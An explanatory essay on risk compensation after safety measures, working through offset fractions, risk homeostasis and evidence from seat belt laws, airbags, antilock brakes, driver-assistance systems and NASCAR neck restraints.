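# Risk compensation after safety measures against rare catastrophes

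## What the question is and how an offset is measured

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when a measure has made them safer, or seems to have. It matters most when the measure guards against catastrophic harm, meaning a rare event that is grave for those affected, whether a fatal crash for one driver or a disaster for a whole society. Such a measure may reduce catastrophic harm and still increase everyday harm, such as minor crashes and treatable infections, which is frequent but smaller per event or spread across many people. The question is how much of the protection the extra risk-taking offsets, and whether total harm can end up higher than it would have been without the measure.

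In 1938, Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn the new stopping distance and keep only the same relative margin as before (quoted in Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*). People now raise similar arguments against limits on artificial intelligence, where a safeguard against a rare disaster can also block legitimate requests.

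At a hypothetical furniture company with many workshops, ten workers a year lose a finger to table saws, so the company fits a guard over every blade. Amputations become rarer, but some workers now push the timber through faster and cut their hands on its edges. The guard's hinge also pinches people. A few workers find the guard a nuisance, so they take awkward pieces out to the yard and cut them with an unguarded hand-held saw.

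### Three routes from protection to harm

The hurrying is risk compensation. The pinching is an engineering side effect, because the device causes the harm without anyone changing their behaviour. The trip to the yard is substitution, a move from the restricted activity to another with its own risks. People often call all three risk compensation, but they need different remedies and can harm different people.

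A worker who hurries may cut himself or hit the colleague beside him with an offcut. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that American car-safety rules had shifted deaths from drivers towards pedestrians. Compensation in response to safety regulation is called the Peltzman effect after him.

Engineering side effects can also harm someone other than the main beneficiary. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites American government counts for the early airbags. Driver-side bags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 people saved for each one killed. Passenger-side bags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or about 5 saved for each one killed. The children's deaths did not require anyone to drive differently, so urging drivers to be careful would not have prevented them, but a design change could. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk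 World* (Wiener, 2020) describes the later remedy, which put children in the back seat and made bags adjust to the occupant, as reducing both risks together.

With substitution, the harm often stays with the people the rule was meant to protect. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, by Rascoff and Revesz, gives the example of the ban on cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that regulators suspected of causing cancer. Consumers switched to saccharin, which studies then linked to cancer too. But the new risk can fall on strangers, as it would if the worker in the yard dropped his saw on a passer-by.

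Rascoff and Revesz also reproduce a grid by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener that sorts side effects by whether the new harm is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. If both are true, it is enough to subtract the new harm from the harm prevented. If the new harm falls on people who gained nothing from the measure, the measure may be unfair even if it reduces total harm.

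None of this shows that safety measures usually have side effects. In *Redistributing Risk*, an essay largely about rules that shifted risk, Whipple grants that many if not most safety actions work without any conspicuous shift. Wiener offers his 1998 list of examples as a sign of how widespread the problem is, but expects that some of its claims are exaggerated.

### The offset fraction

The size of the behavioural response needs a number. The offset fraction is the share of the expected safety gain that changed behaviour eats up:

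offset fraction = 1 − (actual gain ÷ gain expected with behaviour unchanged)

Suppose the company's engineers calculate that the guards will prevent eight of the ten yearly amputations if everyone works as before. But the workers speed up, and the number falls only to four. The guards have prevented six amputations instead of eight, so the offset fraction is 1 − 6/8, or 0.25. If the number had stayed at ten, the fraction would be 1. If it had risen to twelve, the gain would be minus two and the fraction 1.25. This is called backfire, meaning there is more harm with the measure than without it. The fraction can also be negative. If the sight of the guard reminds workers of the blade and only one of them loses a finger, the guards have prevented nine amputations instead of eight, and the fraction is −0.125.

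Traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans used the same arithmetic in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter on his website, Science Serving Society. In his formula, the actual change in safety equals (1 + *f*) times the change that engineers expect, where *f* is a "human behavior feedback" parameter. The offset fraction is −*f*. Evans avoided the term "risk compensation" because it names a cause before anyone has shown one, and because the responses he found in the literature ranged well beyond a partial loss of the expected benefit. The table shows his five ranges alongside the offset fraction.

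| Offset fraction | *f* | Result | Example from the 1991 chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Above 0 | Safer than expected | Possibly the American 55 mph limit of 1974, after which casualty rates also fell on roads outside its scope |
| 0 | 0 | As safe as expected | Protective beams inside car doors, which most drivers do not know about |
| Between 0 and 1 | Between −1 and 0 | Safer, but by less than expected | Studded tyres in Sweden: drivers took a bend faster but kept a larger margin against skidding |
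| 1 | −1 | No change | Driver education and compulsory vehicle inspection |
| Above 1 | Below −1 | Backfire | Painted pedestrian crossings |

One experiment in the chapter comes close to yielding an exact figure. Evans and Herman put drivers in a stationary car at the crossing of two private roads while another car approached at constant speed, and asked for the last moment at which they would still pull out. The experimenters could set the stationary car to accelerate strongly or weakly. Strong acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of physical margin, and they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, using up about 74 per cent of the extra margin. This offset fraction is measured in seconds, and the fraction measured in crashes could differ.

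There is more evidence on painted crossings, but it is rougher. Over five years, cars hit 177 pedestrians at 400 marked crossings and 31 at 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but the rate per user was still about double. Evans attributes this to false security, because the paint reassured pedestrians without slowing drivers. The comparison is between different crossings rather than the same crossings before and after painting, so some of the gap may come from where the city chose to paint.

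The measured offset can also be wrong because the predicted saving, the denominator of the fraction, is wrong. If engineers predict that guards will save eight fingers but the guards could only ever have saved six, a saving of six gives an offset of 0.25 even though nobody changed their behaviour. Driver education may be in the table's "no change" row for this reason. The courses may have taught little that prevents crashes, or drivers may have offset the skill they learned by taking more risks. The engineering estimate should also subtract any harm the device itself causes before behavioural effects are measured. The offset also depends on which injuries are counted, since a company that records only table-saw injuries will miss those in the yard.

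Energy economists have found the same shortfall. According to UKERC's *The Rebound Effect* (2007), more efficient equipment generally saves less energy than engineers estimate, partly because people use more heat or travel more once these cost less. Heun (2025), in *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part I*, calls it "backfire" when energy consumption rises instead of falling.

### Weighing a rare harm against a common one

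An offset fraction works within one kind of harm. It cannot settle whether fewer amputations are worth more cut hands, and for that one needs a net account:

net benefit = catastrophic harm averted − everyday harm added

This is close to the rule Wiener proposed in 1998, which was to maximise the reduction in the target risk minus the new risk that the measure induces. Both terms must be in the same unit, and deaths are adequate to start with.

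Suppose a measure completely ends a hazard that kills 50 people a year, but raises deaths from another hazard by 1 per cent, from 10,000 a year to 10,100. It averts 50 deaths a year and adds 100, a net increase of 50. The offset fraction for the original hazard is zero, because the measure eliminated that hazard, even though total deaths rise. A rise of only half a per cent in deaths from the second hazard would be enough to cancel the benefit.

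A measure might instead halve the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people and has a 1-in-500 chance of happening in any year. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year, so the measure saves 1,000 lives a year on average. The same 1 per cent rise in the common hazard still adds 100 deaths, which leaves a net saving of 900 lives a year. The common hazard would have to rise by 10 per cent to cancel the benefit.

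The second calculation depends heavily on the figure of 1 in 500. If the true chance is 1 in 5,000, halving it saves 100 expected deaths and the measure breaks even. If it is 1 in 50,000, halving it saves ten and the measure does far more harm than good. Two people can agree on every observable fact about the everyday harm and still disagree about the policy, because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is that neither has seen.

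An assessment of a safety measure should count its side benefits as well as its side harms. Rascoff and Revesz argue that analysts of such trade-offs look for hidden harms and ignore hidden benefits, which biases their results against regulation. One of their examples is the US limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which was meant to clean the air but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide by exhaust fumes.

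### Why the evidence is lopsided

Everyday harms are recorded, so a rise in them can be detected. A harm that kills ten thousand people a year causes about 833 deaths a month, and chance alone moves that count up or down by about 29. A 10 per cent rise adds 83 deaths a month, which a statistician would notice within a month or two. A 1 per cent rise takes longer to notice, perhaps four years if nothing else changes, but insurance claims and clinic visits are far more numerous than deaths, so the trend shows up in them sooner.

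When a safety measure averts a catastrophe, there are no deaths to count. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 500, the probability of getting through twenty years without one is about 96 per cent. If the measure halves the yearly chance, that probability rises to 98 per cent. Twenty years without a disaster are therefore almost as likely without the measure as with it, and the 20,000 expected lives it saved in that time do not appear in any table. Defenders of the measure have only a calculation to set against the victims that critics can point to.

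Wiener's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* contrasts the most extreme risks with overfishing and similar problems of shared resources, which societies can learn to manage through experience. Wiener wrote in 2020 that the most extreme risks are too rare for societies to learn about from experience, and too destructive for anyone to wait for the first catastrophe and learn from it.

A fatal crash is rare for one driver, but a large country has thousands every year, so researchers can count both the deaths that a car-safety rule prevents and the deaths it causes. For a disaster that affects a whole society, they can usually count only the deaths that a safety measure causes.

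### Risk homeostasis

The psychologist Gerald Wilde came close to saying that the offset fraction is always 1, which would make most of this measuring pointless. In his theory of risk homeostasis, as Vrolix describes it, people constantly compare the risk they feel with a target level they are willing to accept, and act to close the gap. When a road feels safer than their target, they drive faster or less attentively. Everyone's actions together produce the accident rate, which after a delay influences how dangerous the road feels. In this theory, safety measures can disturb the balance for a while, but only changing the target has a lasting effect. Wilde therefore favoured incentives, such as rewards for drivers who have not crashed.

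Ordinary risk compensation is a much weaker claim. A driver whose car has become safer can give up part of the added safety to drive faster and keep the rest. How much he gives up depends on his tastes, and nothing in this reasoning implies that he must return to the old level of danger. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* also distinguishes compensation, which concerns behaviours that push the actual probability of harm in opposite directions, from homeostasis, a supposed mental mechanism that acts on perceived risk.

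Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, then returned to their earlier levels over about a year. Supporters of the theory cite this as evidence, and it shows that drivers take care when the roads feel dangerous. But we would also expect the return if drivers got used to the new side of the road, even if they had no target level of risk.

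The main objection is that nobody can say how the thermostat works. O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, point out that a real thermostat sends a signal to a furnace, while no plausible signal could make millions of separate drivers take just enough extra risk to hold a national death rate steady. The rate has not held steady either. American road deaths per head fell by 26 per cent between 1966 and 1987, and by another 18 per cent in the following years. Wilde had replied that the rate per head showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, but a rate can end a sixty-year period near where it began and still fall by a quarter during it. Evans adds that the death rate per mile was over 800 per cent higher on some rural American roads than on urban motorways, which is far too large a difference if drivers keep their risk constant.

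Whenever accidents fall, a defender of the theory can answer that the target level of risk "must somehow have changed", as Masliah (2018) points out in *Risk Compensation*. No one can measure the target independently, so no result could then count against the theory. Evans allows that drivers may hold some inner feeling of safety constant. That would be interesting psychology, but it gives no reason to expect safety measures to fail.

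### When people compensate

If the offset is neither always zero nor always complete, it is useful to know what affects its size. In a lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund described compensation as people "using up" their added safety. He proposed four conditions for compensation, which is unlikely if any one of them is missing.

People must notice a safety measure to compensate for it. A worker sees the saw guard every time he cuts, but would not know if the company had bought blades less prone to shatter. The measure must also affect him, by changing either how the task goes or how safe he feels. He needs a motive to behave differently, so a worker on piece rates will probably speed up more than one on an hourly wage. Finally, he must have control over what he does. If a machine feeds the timber at a fixed speed, he cannot hurry however safe he feels. Vrolix notes that drivers have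 a great deal of control because the police do not enforce most traffic laws rigorously.

Hedlund's list can be used to predict whether an offset will occur, but not how large it will be. The traffic evidence best supports the list's first condition. Evans knew of no safety change invisible to road users that had produced a measurable response. Masliah, writing about the same field much later, concludes that adaptation tends to reduce a measure's benefit without eliminating it.

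According to Vrolix, several studies found more compensation for measures that make a crash less likely than for measures that make a crash less injurious, a distinction that the four conditions only imply. A driver feels better grip on every bend and can use it right away to make a faster trip, but he feels no difference from crash protection on an ordinary day. Evans thought that the remoteness of death explained much of this, and that the prospect of a $20 fine holds down speeds more than the link between speed and death does. But he thought people would surely drive with great care in a car packed with dynamite that went off at the slightest bump, because death would then be a real possibility on every trip.

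## Seat belts, airbags and antilock brakes in ordinary driving

In the mid to late 1960s the American federal government made carmakers fit seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel, according to the economist David Henderson on the economics website Econlib. Apart from the brakes, these features make a crash less deadly without making it less likely. Engineers assumed that people would go on driving, and crashing, as before. They estimated that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the features, so the features should have prevented about one death in six.

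In "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975), Peltzman concluded that other changes had cancelled nearly all of the safety gain from regulation, and that regulation had not reduced road deaths.

### Driving intensity

Peltzman's driver trades safety against "driving intensity", a single name for speed, thrills and whatever else he can get only by giving some safety up. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, turns the idea into two equations:

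driving intensity = safety features × accident risk

satisfaction = (1 − accident risk) × driving intensity

The first equation describes how better safety features in a car give the driver more intensity for each unit of risk. The second describes the driver's preference for more intensity and less risk.

When the level of safety features is 1, the driver does best with an intensity of 0.5 and a risk of 50 per cent (the textbook uses unrealistically high risks to keep its graph readable). If the safety features double to 2 and he keeps his intensity at 0.5, his risk halves to 25 per cent, as an engineer would predict, and his satisfaction is 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375. If he instead doubles his intensity to 1, his risk returns to 50 per cent, but his satisfaction rises to 0.5. He therefore takes the whole improvement as faster driving, and the offset fraction is 1.

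This result depends on the equation for satisfaction. Doubling the safety features doubles satisfaction at every level of risk, so the best level of risk stays the same. If heavy traffic stops the driver from going above an intensity of 0.75, however, his risk settles at 37.5 per cent and he keeps half of the predicted gain, an offset fraction of 0.5. With other tastes, he could end up safer than that, or less safe than he was before the improvement. The model gives a reason to expect some response, but the size of that response has to be estimated from data.

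Henderson gives an everyday example of risk compensation. He was driving at 65 to 70 mph when his daughter, who was about seven, asked to undo her belt and fetch a book from the back of the car. He and his wife agreed, and he slowed to 55 until she had the book.

### What Peltzman found, and what he could not show

Measuring the benefit of car safety rules requires knowing how many people would have died without them. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls asking a research assistant to estimate that death rate statistically so that they could compare it with the actual one. The assistant found no benefit. When they looked further, the figures over time implied a trade-off in which some car occupants survived but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

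Seat belts cannot protect pedestrians, so if belts lead to more pedestrian deaths, drivers must be behaving differently. Most later researchers have used the same test.

Peltzman's own evidence for the shift was mixed, since it appeared when he followed the country over time but not when he compared places. In his second publication of that year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), he was more guarded and called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". Driver behaviour was also one of two offsets in his account. The other was the safety that buyers would have demanded without regulation. If they would have chosen belts and padded dashboards anyway, the rules saved fewer lives than the engineers calculated, even if nobody drove differently. Peltzman's "virtually complete" offset is therefore not an offset fraction of 1 in the sense used here,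 because part of the shortfall comes from an inflated prediction.

Critics soon attacked the method. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) contrasted his result with several studies in which belts and federally required designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Peltzman had related trends in published death counts to economic and other variables. National trends do not show whether the cars that hit pedestrians were the ones with the new equipment. Henderson's summary also includes motorcyclists among the people whose deaths rose, and their deaths can rise simply because more people ride motorcycles. Above all, the result depends on a forecast of what would have happened without the rules, and a modest error in that forecast could create a false saving of one death in six or hide a real one.

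### Seat-belt laws

State seat belt laws later gave researchers a better test because states passed them at different times. New York's was the first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. Researchers could compare states that had just passed a law with states that had not, instead of guessing what would have happened without regulation.

The best-known study of this kind is Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, which used data from 1983 to 1997 for all 50 states and the District of Columbia, including roadside counts of belt use. People buckle up more when and where driving is dangerous, so high belt use goes with high death rates even if belts save lives. To correct for this, Cohen and Einav first compared each state with itself over time, then used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. The table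 gives the change in deaths per mile associated with a 10 per cent rise in belt use.

| Comparison | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| All states and years together | 1.1% more | 1.6% more |
| Each state with itself over time | 0.5% fewer | 1.2% fewer |
| Only changes in belt use caused by laws | 1.3% fewer | 0.4% fewer, but not distinguishable from zero |

The apparent severe Peltzman effect, or even backfire, in the top row disappears once the comparison separates the effect of wearing seat belts from differences in how dangerous places are. Some earlier researchers had found similar results and accepted them as evidence of riskier driving.

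In the bottom row, the margin of error for deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists runs from about 2.8 per cent fewer to 2 per cent more, so the effect may not have been zero. But only about 5,000 people a year died outside cars in this period, against 35,000 inside them. Even at the upper end of the range, the extra deaths outside cars would offset only about a fifth of the lives saved inside. Cohen and Einav also ran a version that measured belt use in percentage points. Its best estimate is a rise in deaths outside cars that would offset about an eighth of the lives saved inside, though this too is not distinguishable from zero. At the upper end of its range, the rise would offset about two fifths.

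One of Cohen and Einav's results is consistent with risk compensation. Under "primary" enforcement the police may stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt, while under "secondary" enforcement they need another reason. In one specification, deaths outside cars were about 8 per cent higher under primary laws. The increase vanished when they changed the form of the equation, and they think something other than belts caused it, though they could not say what. They also cite William Evans and John Graham, who in 1991 had found more deaths outside cars after belt laws, though the rise was small compared with the number of lives saved inside them.

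Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Primary laws were associated with 5.4 per cent fewer occupant deaths in the original period and 9 per cent fewer in the longer one. Secondary laws were associated with a smaller reduction, and with a newer statistical method their effect was too small to detect. Most of the estimates for people outside cars were close to zero. But when the paper gave populous states more weight, upgrades from secondary to primary enforcement were associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis. The results therefore don't rule out some compensation in some places.

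Studies of seat belt laws leave much less room for risk homeostasis, which implies that the benefit of a law should fade. Anderson and colleagues followed primary laws year by year and found that the benefit grew, from about 5 per cent fewer occupant deaths in the first year to nearly 9 per cent fewer after four years or more.

Deaths are an indirect measure of how people drive, so a few researchers have watched drivers instead. Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, studied Newfoundland before and after its belt law, which raised use from 16 to 77 per cent of drivers, and found no riskier driving that would reduce the benefit. *Risk compensation or risk reduction?* (2007), an analysis of American state laws, found that people outside cars became safer as belt use rose. By contrast, FEE, a free-market advocacy site, describes a Dutch study in which people who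 did not normally wear belts drove faster and closer to the car in front when they had to wear one. This second-hand account need not conflict with the Newfoundland finding, since people who are buckled in for an experiment may notice the belt at first and stop noticing it after a month.

### Antilock brakes and airbags

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. Drivers notice this on any wet road, so they are more likely to compensate for antilock brakes than for seat belts.

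In the 1980s, a Munich taxi company tested antilock brakes by running cabs with them alongside cabs without them. The two groups had about the same number of accidents, so the offset fraction for accidents was close to 1. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes the cab had, saw sharper cornering and more conflicts with other traffic in the cabs with antilock brakes. Taxi drivers are unusual, though, because they earn more if they finish a trip sooner and they spend enough hours in the car to learn exactly what its brakes can do. Under Hedlund's conditions, both factors make compensation more likely.

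The trial had a great advantage because the drivers had not bought the brakes themselves. In ordinary car sales, cautious people tend to choose safer cars. Suppose cautious drivers have four accidents a year per hundred cars and careless drivers have eight. If only the cautious drivers buy airbags, cars with airbags will have half as many accidents per car as those without, even if the airbags do nothing. A researcher who ignores this selection will attribute the effect of the owners' caution to the airbags. The bias can also run the other way, if people buy airbags because they know they drive badly or have a dangerous commute. One study from the 1990s found that injury claims rose after car models gained airbags, and later researchers argued that the models' new users, including people in rental cars, might explain the rise.

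Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, tried to separate the effect of airbags and antilock brakes from differences between the drivers who acquire them. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to accident records for 1992 to 1996, when many people were switching to cars with the new equipment. In their sample, 271 drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. They jointly estimated who acquires the equipment and who has accidents, using insurance discounts and previous ownership of such a car as factors that should affect what a driver buys but not whether he crashes.

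Winston and colleagues found that buyers of airbags and antilock brakes were mostly people one would call safety-conscious. They were more often married, for instance, and airbag buyers more often had some college education. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips.

The data are too thin to show full offset, though people often cite this study as finding it. The original sample contained 646 accidents, of which only 16 involved an evident injury or worse. The best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of such an injury by about 20 per cent, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. In a footnote, Winston and colleagues compare this with an official prediction of up to 40 per cent, which gives an offset fraction of 0.5. The margin of error then runs from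 about −0.7, a large bonus, to 1.7, a clear backfire. The prediction is also uncertain, because earlier in the paper they report that engineers expected airbags to cut injuries by 20 per cent and deaths by up to 40 per cent. If 20 per cent is the right benchmark for injuries, the best estimate of the offset is zero.

The method for separating the driver's effect from the device's is also open to doubt, since a person who has owned two cars with airbags may well be more careful than one who has owned none. Two of the three authors have since come close to saying so. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) write that driver temperament contaminates nearly every variable one might use for this purpose.

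Even if the 2006 result is right, it describes people who chose the equipment. Winston and colleagues suggest that cautious drivers already have nearly as much safety as they want, so they use the extra safety to drive faster. Careless drivers don't think the equipment is worth its price. Once the law requires airbags in every new car, careless drivers get them too, and they could respond differently.

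### Driver-assistance systems

Newer cars can warn the driver that he is drifting out of his lane, or brake for him if he fails to react. Peltzman's question applies to these systems too, since a driver who relies on them may stop watching the road.

Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, matched every speeding ticket the Israeli police issued in 2018 to the model of the car, across 2.6 million cars and 6,318 models. They looked at three systems, which warn of lane drift, a car close ahead and pedestrians. Models with one of these systems had roughly 11 to 14 per cent more speeding tickets than models without it, after allowing for mileage, the number of cars and the type of car.

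Vertlib and colleagues then took account of parking tickets, as a sign that a model's drivers tend to break rules. The link between warning systems and speeding disappeared for models without parking tickets and grew stronger as parking tickets increased. They conclude that the systems encourage speeding only among people already prone to violations. This is plausible and would matter a great deal, because a small group of bad drivers could then account for most of the compensation. But the data describe car models rather than individual drivers. Cars with warning systems are mostly newer, and their owners may have been faster drivers all along. A model can also have more parking tickets because many of its owners live in cities. Speeding tickets don't measure crashes, either, and a car that brakes automatically could be safer on balance even if its driver speeds a little more.

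Evidence on crashes is more favourable. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026), in *AI at the Wheel*, used nine years of records covering all registered cars and accidents in Texas. Carmakers often add assistance systems to one version of a model before another, so the researchers could compare cars that were otherwise nearly the same. The systems cut the risk of any accident by 11 to 14 per cent and the risk of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. Because these results come from real roads, they already include the effects of any speeding and inattention the systems provoked. However, the estimates depend on the details of the analysis, and an earlier draft put the reduction in all accidents at more than 50 per cent.

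Insurance claims are useful for studying everyday harm because they include minor bumps that never reach a police file. According to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026), the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurance research body, studied Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023 and found that assistance systems reduced claims. The benefit increased as Mazda bundled and updated the features. If drivers were offsetting the safety gain by driving carelessly at low speeds, one would expect to see it in claims for collisions and damaged property.

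American road deaths fell by 6.7 per cent in 2025, to an estimated 36,640, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Better cars probably contributed, but too many other things change from year to year for the national total to show how much.

### Faster travel is worth something

Henderson was present when Peltzman first presented his results at a workshop in Los Angeles, and he raised an objection that still applies to most of this literature. If safer cars let people drive more intensely, people benefit by arriving sooner. Peltzman was asking whether the rules had achieved their stated goal of fewer deaths and injuries, not adding up all the costs and benefits. Winston and colleagues make the same point about airbags and antilock brakes, which may have benefited drivers in a way their promoters never intended.

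A device with an offset fraction of 1 can still be worth having, because a driver who is exactly as likely to die as before but gets home ten minutes earlier is better off. But the pedestrian he passes faces a faster car and receives none of the saved time, so a shift of deaths from inside the car to outside it would be a more serious objection to a safety rule than an offset that the driver bears himself.

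### How large the offset is

Maheshri and Winston argue that the standard evidence on belts exaggerates their value. Crash tests and police reports suggest that wearing a belt cuts deaths by 40 to 60 per cent, while studies of whole states find reductions of around 10 per cent. Police reports cover only people who crashed, so they don't show whether belted drivers crash more often. For example, a group of drivers might have 100 crashes and 10 deaths without belts. With belts, they feel safer and have 150 crashes and 9 deaths. The death rate per crash falls by 40 per cent, from 10 per cent to 6, but the number of deaths falls by only 10 per cent.

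Compensation on this scale, a 50% increase in crashes, would kill many more pedestrians, but the state studies find no such rise in pedestrian deaths. Cohen and Einav also checked accident counts from 17 states and found no significant increase as belt use rose.

Most of the gap arises simply because the figure of 40 to 60 per cent is the fall in risk for one person who starts wearing a belt, whereas a law changes the habits of only some people. Before the laws, belt use averaged about 30 per cent, and a primary law raised it by about 22 percentage points. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45 per cent and nobody drives differently, a rise from 30 to 52 per cent should reduce occupant deaths by about 11 per cent. Anderson and colleagues measured falls of 5.4 per cent in the shorter period and 9 per cent in the longer one, which gives a rough offset fraction of 0.2 to 0.5.

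Even that is probably too high, because it attributes the whole shortfall to riskier driving. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law and were already less likely to crash, so the law saves fewer lives than the average risk would suggest. For belts, the better studies support an offset between zero and a half, more likely in the lower part of that range. For airbags, the Washington data cannot distinguish no offset from a complete one. Driver assistance has an offset below 1 for crashes, since crashes fell in Texas, but nobody can calculate it without a reliable estimate of how much the systems would reduce crashes if drivers didn't change how they drove. Only the Munich taxis come close to a complete offset, and their drivers could feel the device working at every corner and had a financial incentive to drive faster.

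## Neck restraints and safer cars in motor racing

Racing drivers, like the Munich taxi drivers, earn more by going faster and know well how their cars behave. They should therefore be among the people most likely to take more risk when given safety equipment. Economists have mostly studied NASCAR, the American stock-car series, in which about forty cars race at a time, usually on oval tracks.

### A cleaner test than the road

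O'Roark writes in *Safety at the racetrack* that several factors that complicate highway statistics hardly matter in NASCAR. Officials postpone races when it rains, nobody races drunk, and the drivers are all professionals who know the dangers. The economist Russell Sobel says in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that he could in effect watch the same drivers respond to changes in their cars on the same tracks and in the same weather. Compulsory equipment also avoids the selection problem in the airbag studies, because cautious and careless drivers get it at the same time.

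NASCAR also keeps good records. After each race it lists the "cautions", the periods when officials slowed the field because of an accident, a spin, a stalled car or debris. *Counting Accidents* (2022), a post on the racing science blog Building Speed, traces these figures back to the 1980s. NASCAR began using crash recorders in 2002, and *Crash protection of stock car racing drivers* uses data from 2,925 crashes.

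Every driver gets a device on the same day, so there is no group without it to use for comparison, unlike under the state seat belt laws. Researchers have to compare earlier races with later ones, and anything else that changed in between can look like an effect of the device.

### Safer cars, more accidents

The best-known study is Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007). It covers 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect*, which describes car safety as the chance that a driver gets hurt if an accident happens. Total injuries are that chance multiplied by the number of accidents, so injuries can fall even if safer cars have more accidents.

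Sobel and Nesbit found that a 10 per cent improvement in car safety led to about 2 per cent more reckless driving, but total injuries still fell. To calculate the offset fraction, suppose that 1,000 accidents injure 100 drivers. If cars become 10 per cent safer and nobody drives differently, 90 drivers are injured. If accidents also rise by 2 per cent, to 1,020, and 9 per cent of them injure a driver, the expected number is 91.8. The safer cars then prevent 8.2 injuries instead of 10, so the offset fraction is 0.18. This treats 2 per cent more recklessness as 2 per cent more accidents, which is only approximately right.

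The drivers changed over those two decades, and the newer ones might have been more reckless. Sobel and Nesbit therefore looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty and Bobby Allison, and found that they too had more accidents as the cars became safer. This is a useful check, though the five were also getting older and racing against different people.

*On the Road Again*, a later paper about car insurance, ranks this study among the most conclusive evidence for the Peltzman effect. The study is good evidence that the effect exists among racing drivers, but also that it can be small, since these drivers kept about four fifths of the protection.

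### The neck restraint

Between 2000 and February 2001, four drivers in NASCAR's three national series died of fractures at the base of the skull. The last was Dale Earnhardt, a seven-time champion. NASCAR's *A legacy of safety* explains that this injury happens when the belts stop the driver's body and his head keeps going. A head-and-neck restraint, usually called by the brand name HANS, makes the head and body move together.

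The device already existed, but few drivers chose to wear it. Some worried about an engineering side effect, that it would slow their escape from a burning car, but this did not happen in practice. ABC News' *Is NASCAR Racing Too Dangerous?*, published after Earnhardt's death, reported that the device might have saved seven of the last ten NASCAR drivers killed. NASCAR made head-and-neck restraints compulsory later in 2001.

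Crash data from CART, another American racing series, give an idea of the device's effect apart from any change in drivers' behaviour. *Medical and Technical Outcomes of HANS® Use in CART* (2002) examined 28 incidents involving 33 drivers. Past experience with crashes of that force suggested there would be about five head injuries (15 per cent of cases) and two or three neck injuries (7.5 per cent). There was one minor head injury and no broken or dislocated necks, though eight drivers had neck complaints that cleared up within three weeks. The sample is small enough that luck may have played a part. If each driver had a 7.5 per cent risk of neck injury, a group of 33 would have none about one time in thirteen even if the device did nothing.

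Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied NASCAR accidents using data that, unlike Sobel and Nesbit's, cover the introduction of the restraint. Ross (2009), in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*, quotes their description of the restraint as a "radical and discrete" improvement. Such a sudden change is easier to study than twenty years of gradual ones. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Pope and Tollison write that the restraint "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" but increased the number of accidents per race. They also found a greater risk to spectators and pit crews.

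If protection is nearly complete, extra accidents barely reduce the driver's benefit. Suppose a restraint prevents 90 per cent of serious injuries in a crash, and accidents then rise by a fifth. What would have been 100 serious injuries without the restraint becomes 12, rather than the 10 expected if accidents had not risen, and the offset fraction is about 0.02. Accidents would have to rise tenfold to cancel the gain. The restraint does not protect spectators and pit crews, so additional accidents only increase their risk. They are in the position of the pedestrians in Peltzman's account, and in motor racing researchers did find the shift of harm to bystanders that the better seat belt studies mostly failed to find.

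### How many crashes for each life

Andrew Maness later studied 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013. *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* (2014), a post on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, reports his finding that a 10 per cent improvement in driver safety increased recklessness by as much as 3.8 per cent. The same arithmetic as before gives an offset fraction of at most about 0.34. Maness also estimated that three measures together increased the number of wrecked cars by 3.6 per cent: the neck restraint, the energy-absorbing walls that tracks installed between 2002 and 2005, and the Car of Tomorrow, a safer design that NASCAR introduced in 2007.

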